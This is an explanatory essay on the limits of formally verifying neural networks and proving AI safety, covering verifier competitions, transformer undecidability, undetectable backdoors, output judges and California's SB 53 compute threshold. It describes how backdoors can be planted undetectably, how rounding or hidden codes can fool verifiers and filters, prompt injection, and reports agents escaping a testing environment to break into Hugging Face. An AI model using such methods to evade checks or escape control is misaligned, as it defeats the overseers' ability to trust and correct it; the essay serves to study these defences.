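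The 95 per cent figure applies to problem sets that the entrants voted into the main track, not to neural networks in general. In 1,080 of the problems, the network is a classifier with only about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers only what the classifier does with ranges of those numbers, not what the language model does.

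The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, appeared in only 18 problems in 2026, and some of those allowed changes to only one pixel. A set of problems designed to test attention used vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set and made the models small because transformers are hard to verify. These transformers labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is nearly 5,000 times as large as VGG-16 and about nine million times as large as the transformers.

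Verifiers can be wrong. In 2025 three tools gave 62 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool that relies on sampling and doesn't guarantee that its "proved" verdicts are right. Kaulen and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output proofs that other software could check. Until then, anyone who relies on a verdict has to trust the whole verifier, which is far more complicated than a 300-line proof checker. Verifiers have become easier to build, however. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write one in two months, and it came second in 2026.

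### What attention adds

Attention gives each token a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of values calculated from the tokens. This is harder to bound than a ReLU unit. If there are two tokens and each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, each weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have the value 1, their weighted average is exactly 1 because the weights add up to 1. But a verifier that bounds each weight separately can prove only that the average is between 0.54 and 1.46. Over many layers, such errors can make the final bounds useless.

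*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes the exact minimum of attention's weighted average of token values when each token's score can vary within a range. Raising one token's score pulls the average towards that token's value, so the average is lowest when every score is at one end of its range. In experiments with small attention layers, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, while an older method took 1.8 to 19.2 seconds and gave looser bounds.

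However, it treats the scores as independent, whereas in a real transformer they all depend on the same input. Transformers also multiply quantities that both vary with the input, which ReLU networks don't do. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) names these products and softmax as the main extra difficulties and describes transformer verification as underexplored.

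### Transformers that read texts of any length

Theorists have studied whether there is any text that makes a transformer give a certain output. A method that could always prove or disprove that the model never gives that output would settle this question.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every idealised encoder, whether there is a text it accepts. An encoder here is a transformer that reads a text and outputs one number, which determines whether it accepts the text. For any tiling puzzle of a certain kind, such an encoder can be built to accept only texts that describe a correct solution. Deciding whether the encoder accepts any text would therefore decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do for every such puzzle. The proof assumes that texts can be any length and that the numbers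 labelling their positions can grow without limit. The question remains undecidable even if the number of bits used to store each value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

Real chips use a fixed number of bits for each number, so the position labels must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues showed that this makes the question decidable. But the question can still be NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no algorithm can answer it for every model in a time that grows only polynomially with the model's size. This limit is proven, whereas the similar limit for NP-complete problems is only believed to hold.

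*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies models with unique hard attention, where each token attends to only one position instead of averaging over many. Such a model can check that a text counts correctly in binary from 0000 to 1111, and accept only texts that contain all 16 numbers in order. With n digits, the text must contain 2ⁿ numbers. By using these numbered entries as the memory of a simulated computer, the paper constructs models whose shortest accepted text is even longer. Its length can grow as fast as a double exponential such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. Testing the model only on shorter texts would never reveal an input it accepts.

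One paper concludes that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for these models. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with exponential memory, and under standard assumptions solving it takes doubly exponential time. The result also holds when the model uses a fixed number of bits. Attention that chooses only one position is a simplification, but earlier research connects these models to softmax transformers with fixed precision.

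Verification becomes undecidable again when a transformer uses softmax attention with unlimited precision. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, even for models with just two attention layers and no information about word order. Such a model can count tokens and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it could accept a text only if the numbers of a's, b's and c's satisfy a² + b² = c², as three a's, four b's and five c's do. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether it accepts any text.

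These results are about models that read a text and give one answer, whereas a chatbot also reads its own output. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem then applies, so no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of input-output behavior for all such transformers.

Deployed models limit both the text length and the number of bits, so these undecidability results don't apply to them directly, but the problem remains hard. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that with both limits, proving that an output never occurs is co-NP-complete even for transformers with two attention layers of one head each. Proving that a ReLU network has no violation is also co-NP-complete.

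### Hard in general, easy in particular

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites several of these results to argue that nobody can give general guarantees that an AI system is aligned with human intentions. But it says the results are worst-case, and that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

The hardness theorem for ReLU networks applies to the ACAS Xu networks, but the solver typically needed about a thousand splits instead of 2³⁰⁰. The networks in the hardness proofs are built to encode puzzles, whereas the ACAS Xu networks learned a fairly smooth function of five numbers. Nobody knows in advance which kind a large language model will resemble. A model that has learned to do logic puzzles may well pose some of the same difficulty.

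The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it represents the function it computes. One VNN-COMP problem set uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make its properties harder to prove without changing its outputs. Another set uses training methods meant to make networks easier to verify. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask developers to train networks with verification in mind, rather than try to verify whatever networks developers produce. Such training has worked for small networks, but it is unclear whether a large language model trained this way would still be useful.

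Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list, which means 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists for four numbers from 0 to 63.

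A shorter proof uses the fact that the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it. It can check how much more attention the model pays to larger numbers than to smaller ones, how reliably the model copies them, and how much the rest of the network could interfere, rather than checking whole lists. Across 102 proof strategies tried on 151 models, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more accurate understanding of the model gave a stronger guarantee for the same proof length.

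The main obstacle was noise in the trained weights, which contain many small irregularities that no simple explanation covers. A proof has to assume that these could all add up in the worst way. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later extended the approach to the ReLU layer of a small transformer that does modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Both projects used toy models trained for a single task. To apply the approach to a language model, someone would first have to explain most of what the model does, and the unexplained remainder would have to be small enough for the proof to still give a useful result.

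### When rounding breaks the proof

Like the kernel proofs described earlier, many verifiers reason about real numbers and ignore rounding. A network with only one unit shows how this can go wrong:

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

Over the real numbers, y equals x whenever x is between 0 and 1, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The chip therefore returns 0 for every x in the range, and the property fails on all of them even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

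Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a unit, but someone trying to deceive a verifier could add one. Failures also happen in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took image classifiers that a verifier had certified as robust and found images within the certified range that the networks misclassified when run.

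The verifier's own arithmetic is another source of error. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed. It regularly checked how much error had built up and recalculated if there was too much, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

Rounding has even made the competition difficult to score. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Earlier contests had allowed a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. The 2026 organisers ran every counterexample with a fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the scoring reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

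One remedy is to prove the property with a margin large enough to cover rounding error. When a chip adds up 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about 0.024 per cent of the sum of the products' absolute values. This limit holds for any order of addition, unless a number is too large or too small for the format. A verifier can allow for this error at every layer and check that the property still holds. At least one of the competing tools, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the allowances build up from layer to layer, and the 16-bit and 8-bit formats common in large models round much more coarsely, so the margin in a deep network may be too small.

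Another remedy is to deploy a network that uses only whole numbers, like the converted models in some zero-knowledge proofs. As long as no result is too large for the format, whole-number addition gives the same answer in any order. The verifier can then analyze the exact arithmetic the chip performs, including any step that rounds a result to fewer bits.

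## Why the absence of a dangerous capability resists proof

The verifiers that checked ACAS Xu proved exact statements about numbers, such as which of five scores was lowest. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want proof of a much broader claim, that a model can't help anyone make one. Written out in full, the claim might look like this:

```
For every fine-tuning run F within a budget B,
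for every surrounding program S and set of tools T,
for every prompt x and every person h:
    model M, after F and inside S with access to T,
    does not help h, starting from x, to cause harm H.
```

A model that refuses a request in a chat window may answer it when someone rewords the prompt, runs the model in a loop with a web browser, or fine-tunes it for a few hundred steps. A proof that the model lacks a dangerous capability would have to cover all of these cases.

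### Which parts of the claim are exact

A hash identifies M exactly, and the possible prompts form a finite list, though one far too long to try.

A budget in FLOP gives "every fine-tuning run" an exact meaning. A training program that stops after 10²⁰ steps can read only a limited amount of data, so there are finitely many such runs. A budget in dollars is less exact because computing gets cheaper. If B is enough to train a dangerous model from scratch, the claim is false of every model, since fine-tuning could overwrite the weights. Small budgets can be a problem too, since Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter at less than $100.

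The set of surrounding programs can be defined exactly if the claim limits their length and running time. But some of those programs contain a second, more dangerous model and use M only to pass on its answers. Whoever writes the claim would have to exclude them while keeping ordinary programs in which several models work together, and there is no agreed rule for doing so. The tools are even harder to define, because they include search engines, other companies' models and laboratory machines, which nobody can describe mathematically and which will change after the proof is finished. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use the knowledge filtered out of their training data when it was in the prompt, so a better search engine could make the claim false without any change to the model.

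A model helps a person if they achieve more with it than they would have without it. A page of textbook chemistry may help a beginner but not a professor. A formal definition of "help" would therefore need a formal description of what each person knows and can do, which nobody has.

Whether a capability is harmful depends on facts about the world. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This is harmless as far as we know today. If a new pathogen is later found to rely on a similar binding process, the same skill could become dangerous even though the model and its answers have not changed. Even familiar cases are unclear. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether lying to someone or trespassing on their land counts as harm, and how likely an injury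 has to be before an action counts as harmful.

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so in exact arithmetic a model that samples at random can produce any text, including a weapon recipe, although the probability may be too small to matter. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines safety training that changes how likely each output is without making any possible output impossible. After such training, "the model never prints this text" is still false, so the claim has to state a probability that the parties will accept.

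A drafter can avoid most of these problems by writing a judge, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A judge, together with limits on everything else, makes the claim exact. Melo and colleagues assume such a judge in their argument for AI systems that always halt, and say defining it would be the main practical difficulty. A proof would then show that the judge returns "acceptable" for every answer, and its value would depend on how reliably the judge returns "unacceptable" for harmful ones.

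### Presence is easier to show than absence

A tester needs only one example to show that a model has a capability. The tester can publish the prompt, the settings, the random seed and the answer, and anyone with the weights can repeat the run. If the weights are secret, a zero-knowledge proof can confirm that the model produced the answer. People may still disagree about whether the answer is dangerous, but nobody has to search for more examples.

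Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability means ruling out every way of eliciting it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as a basic difference between safety research, which has to demonstrate what nobody can make a system do, and most AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do. If testers spend a month trying to get dangerous help from a model and fail, they have shown only that they did not find a way in that time, and another team with a better idea might find one quickly.

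*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this asymmetry as a theorem. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. Each decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. If a program breaks the rule after 5,000 steps, the number 5,000 is good evidence, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that many steps and observe the violation. But no system of evidence can cover every program that obeys the rule, since a program that has obeyed it so far might break it at the next step.

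One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every practical test, but nobody can certify that it is safe without proving the conjecture.

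For some rules, a gatekeeper can't reliably confirm violations either. Suppose a program's published output must not depend on a secret. The gatekeeper can run the program with two different secrets and compare the outputs. If one run publishes a number and the other has published nothing so far, the second run may never publish anything, which would leak information about the secret, or it may just be slow.

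### The case from undecidability

Like Rice's theorem, Pérez-Acle's result is about programs that can run forever, whereas real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita makes perhaps the most thorough attempt to show that finiteness does not make a general guarantee achievable.

A general AI system may run on many kinds of hardware and in many surroundings, and a complete guarantee would have to cover all of them, however large. The logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can recognise every logical statement that is true in all finite structures. The proof describes a computer's run as a grid of time steps and memory cells. A finite grid can fit the description of a complete run only if the computer eventually halts. An algorithm that could recognise every statement true of all finite grids could therefore recognise every computer that never halts, which no algorithm can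 do.

If an AI system can rewrite itself, a safety proof for the current version may not apply to the next. A regulator would therefore like an algorithm that reads the current version and decides whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. Gumbau Mezquita shows that, for a broad class of rewriting rules, this is again a question about what a program computes, so Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that answers it in every case. He also argues that an AI supervisor able to follow everything a general system does must be equally general, and would need a supervisor of its own.

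The argument also applies to regular testing. For any checker that examines a finite set of inputs at each stage and passes a system that behaves well on them, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, so the checker passes every one.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by a shorter route. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, a system A judges whether programs always stop, and someone gives it this program:

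```
G:
    ask A whether G always stops
    if A answers "yes", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If A answered "yes", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. If A is safe, it therefore never answers "yes", so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Humans can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI.

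### What each side has shown

A regulator usually wants to know about one model, not every possible system. If the claim limits the prompts, programs and fine-tuning runs, it covers a finite number of cases, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem no longer applies. The theorem about self-modification applies to systems that rewrite themselves by an unrestricted rule. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that developers could allow only a small set of approved changes, or make the system wait for a new check after each change. He fairly notes that these measures sacrifice generality or speed, but many developers might accept that.

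His result about testing depends on knowing in advance which inputs the checker will examine. A checker who picks inputs at random afterwards would quickly catch a system that misbehaves on every input outside that known set, but probably not one that fails only on rare inputs.

Panigrahy and Sharan's result has little to do with dangerous capabilities, because they call a system "safe" if it is never wrong. A system could meet that definition and still give correct instructions for making a weapon. The problem that the system A cannot solve is also unusual, because it is constructed only to contradict A. They prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers, but they say looser definitions of safety and trust could still be useful in practice.

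In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is safely contained. The theorem concerns only a machine's inputs and outputs, and Fox objects that people apply it too widely. Fox points out that a machine could leak a secret without printing it, by writing it into memory that someone is watching and then erasing it. Two machines with the same outputs can therefore differ in whether they are contained, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question. Speed can matter too, since a self-driving bus that takes a minute to choose the right way to avoid a crash acts too late if it had only a second.

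Fox's objection exposes a gap in one argument, but Fox does not prove that containment is decidable and suspects that it isn't. A property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable, as Gajser's result on running time shows. Regulators care most about whether a model gives out weapon recipes, and Fox's objection is weakest there because that is mostly a question about the model's outputs.

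Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose building systems only from parts that preserve a property. This works well for some properties. Each layer of a network takes a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers finishes. If the last operation limits every number to between 0 and 1, the output stays in that range whatever the other layers do. It is an open question whether harmlessness can be built up this way. Großmann argues that it generally can't, because well-behaved systems can form a harmful group. For example, three assistants could each answer an innocent question, and their answers could combine into a dangerous recipe. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that running a model in an agent's loop can remove the guarantee that it halts, and suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

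Whether a program will take a forbidden action within a time limit is decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that it can still be hard to decide. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore spend nearly the whole time limit on some of them, and running each program in isolation and watching it would work about as well.

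This limit applies only to a checker that must judge every program correctly. A gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, a short test usually gave the right answer. The hard cases were mostly programs built to defeat the checker.

### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

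A developer could deliberately build such a case with a network of ordinary size. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on its own records, but the company may have planted a backdoor. Using a secret key, the company can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

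"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can put a backdoor into any model and hide it from inspectors who can send the model inputs but can't see its weights. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and the altered model differ. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

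The paper's other main theorem covers only two simple training methods. For these, no algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the model can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data. The first method, random Fourier features, fits a simple model to randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input. The second produces networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units.

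The theorem for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. The theorem for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

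The theorem implies that any fast program that never certifies a model with such a backdoor must also fail to certify almost all honestly trained models. If it certified more of them, its verdicts would distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out for any fast program. This limit applies to what an inspector can learn from the model alone, so the developer can still supply other evidence, such as a record of how it made the model.

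*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets. The theorem assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions) and that a very strong form of obfuscation is possible. For language models, it also assumes a method for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

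Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Their theorem compares a backdoored model with an honest model obfuscated in the same way, so a regulator could avoid the problem by refusing to approve obfuscated models. For a large language model released with ordinary weights, nobody has proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who holds the weights, but nobody has a method that would reliably find one either.

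### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that backdoors of the kind that works in any model can survive a little extra training meant to disable them. Adding random noise to each input could spoil the small change that activates a backdoor, but the defender has to know how large that change might be. A developer who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that withstands it, and enough noise to be safe may make the model useless.

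*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a more promising approach, which tries to remove backdoors without detecting them. The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to some questions, but the user doesn't know which. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 17 + 40, which is 57. The user then asks for 25 − 40, which is 85 modulo 100, and finally for 57 + 85, which is 42. Even if someone has sabotaged the answer to 17 + 25, the user almost never asks that question. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer removes most of the remaining errors.

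The same idea works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. For a suspicious input, the defender runs the model on two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer. The median of many such estimates is safe even if the model has a backdoor, as long as the model is accurate on most inputs, which is easy to test. However, small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of values in each input. Similar methods exist for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

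They also prove that no such method can work without some assumption about the correct answers. Nobody knows of a suitable assumption for language, where the right reply to a prompt is far from a linear function of its tokens. The method guarantees only that the defender gets essentially the same answers a clean model would give. If honest training on the same data would have taught the model to design a weapon, removing the backdoor would leave that ability in place.

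### Controlling the training run

A developer could instead prove that it trained the model correctly, if it could carry out the computation described earlier. But a dishonest developer can plant the backdoors that survive inspection of the weights without changing the training data or program. It only has to choose the "random" numbers that the program starts from, and even if it reveals them, no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones.

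Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Any of these would add little to the work of proving the rest of the run.

They see a more serious problem when the customer is buying expertise as well as computing power. Proving that a program ran correctly is useful if the customer chose the program. But a company that develops a large language model usually chooses the architecture, data and training method, so a verifier would have to examine all those choices for hidden purposes. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor, and a training run that included them could still have a perfect proof of training.

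Control over training can rule out some forms of secret tampering, but it can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Models learn many abilities that nobody planned, and a dangerous one can emerge even when nobody has tampered with the training.

### Guarding the output

Melo and colleagues suggest putting a judge between the model and the user instead of proving anything about the model itself. The user receives the model's answer if the judge approves it, and otherwise receives a fixed reply that the judge is known to approve, such as a refusal. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, every answer the user sees has the judge's approval. The proof is only a few lines long and holds for any model, including one with an undetectable backdoor.

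A judge that blocks forbidden actions as a program attempts them is very useful when the rule is exact. It can reliably block a particular string, or stop an agent from calling any function that isn't on an approved list. Pérez-Acle's result on time limits also favours this approach, since this blocking takes about as much computation as the best possible check that is always right.

It is much less useful against "help with a weapon", because the judge has to recognise such help. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter outside the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that in some settings filtering the answers is infeasible too. Roughly, the user and the model may share a code that would take the filter too long to break. The paper concludes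 that a safe system can't put its intelligence and its judgment in separate components.

Like the backdoor theorems, this is a worst-case result. It shows that some models defeat every efficient filter, but not how often ordinary models do. Filters also have trouble in practice. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which classifiers meant to detect these instructions did little better than chance when the attack worked by manipulating the context. A judge that reads one answer at a time can also miss a plan spread over twenty conversations.

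The few-line proof covers only answers that pass through the judge. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads published ones, can run the model without the judge. The judge then gives no protection against the fine-tuning runs, surrounding programs and tools in the original claim.

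## California's compute threshold as a stand-in for capability

Since nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, lawmakers have mostly regulated AI by something they can measure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) relies on the amount of computation used to train a model. Training compute is a stand-in, a provable property used in place of an unprovable one it is thought to track.

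According to the California Department of Technology, which has to review the law's definitions every year, a "frontier model" is a foundation model, or general-purpose model, trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Because integer operations count, a developer can't get under the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The definition doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic data or to train a teacher model, so the disputes described earlier about what counts as training could arise here too.

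Under the law, anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". According to the National Law Review, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner in urgent cases. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers.

### From a compute figure to a claim about capability

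If the line is meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, it relies on an argument like this:

```
This model took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train.
No model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer can do X.
Therefore, this model cannot do X.
```

The logic is valid, and a developer could in principle prove the compute figure. But the claim that models under the threshold can't do X only summarises what people have seen in models built and tested so far. Suppose that 5 per cent of models under the threshold can do X. Replacing the developer's own compute figure with a cryptographic proof would make it harder to lie about compute, but even a perfect proof would leave a 5 per cent chance that a given model under the threshold can do X.

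Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, describe what models typically achieve with a given amount of compute. The argument requires a limit on what anyone could achieve with that compute, including developers whose methods are secret, and scaling laws don't provide one.

A capable model can therefore fall below the threshold because its developer had better algorithms or data, while a harmless model can exceed it because its developer used wasteful or outdated methods. Erben and colleagues also point to merged models, whose compute may add up faster than their capabilities.

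The EU's AI Act lets both kinds of error be corrected. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and regulators can designate a model below the threshold if they find that it poses such a risk.

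California's threshold is less flexible. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's supporters narrowed it to meet objections, including by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation whom the law covers. In the law's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

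### The case for compute

Erben and colleagues think compute is the best available stand-in for capability, mainly because regulators can use it early. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the weights or the data. Compute is also hard to game, at least with current methods, because a developer who cuts it to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model.

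Training costs also rise with compute, so a compute threshold helps spare small developers. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. At the same price per FLOP, 10²⁶ would cost about $70 million, far more than most start-ups or universities can spend on one model.

These advantages closely match the criteria California has set for its own officials. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider five things, three of which concern how easily people can tell whether a model is covered. Developers should be able to tell before training if possible, the test should be simple, and outside parties should be able to verify the answer.

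The evidence that compute improves performance is strong for next-token prediction. Erben and colleagues show results for 231 language models, in which larger training runs generally led to better predictions. They also cite a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim, one of their co-authors, and Leonie Koessler on the relationship between compute and capability. But their recommendation is narrower than the argument above. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and they advise against using it to track a specific level of capability over time.

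### How well the link has held up

A model can predict the next token well without being able to do a particular dangerous task. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A regulator worried about biological weapons cares about a few specific skills, where the link to compute is weakest.

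Models once needed, for example, about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. Researchers later fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, and its score rose from 45 to 68 per cent. The fine-tuning used about 2 per cent as much compute as the model's earlier training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. Small models of this kind seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, but a model might be dangerous without that flexibility.

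Reasoning at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 100, uses roughly 100 times as much compute on the answer and may do much better on hard problems, but its training compute stays the same. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out of the threshold because a model's users mostly decide how much of it to use. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but a proved training total then doesn't limit what someone can get out of the model by using more compute per answer.

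In 2025 Erben and colleagues described two ways in which compute thresholds could fail. Developers might keep making the same base model more capable through further training that adds little to total compute, or algorithms might improve faster than training runs grow. They saw no sign of the first and considered the second more pressing, but still thought compute was growing faster than efficiency. They recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

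A disclosure from Anthropic has since made that advice look doubtful. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute. If the EU had already raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, most of that year's Claude models would have fallen below it, and regulators would have had to designate them one at a time.

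Because the statement covers only most of the models, it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The statement therefore shows that very capable models can fall below California's threshold, but not that the most capable ones do. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but it doesn't make the company's other models frontier models.

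The disclosure also weakens one of the checks that Erben and colleagues propose. They suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, since the developer may have understated the figure. But an honest developer with unusually efficient methods would get the same result.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many people expected SB 53 to cover this kind of event, but state officials said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

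McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold for leaving the incident outside the rules. That may be right, but the officials' statement is not clear evidence for it, because a reporting threshold can depend on how much harm an incident did as well as on which model was involved. If the harm was too small to count, a lower compute threshold would not have changed the outcome. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the model was above the compute threshold, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

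OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the incident led it to ask California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In November the state published a review of its AI safety rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. It could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The 10²⁶ definition doesn't appear in the announcement. If the standards did apply to all AI companies, the exact threshold would matter less, since a developer below it would still have some duties.

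Under a separate timetable for the definition, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that.

### How long a fixed line lasts

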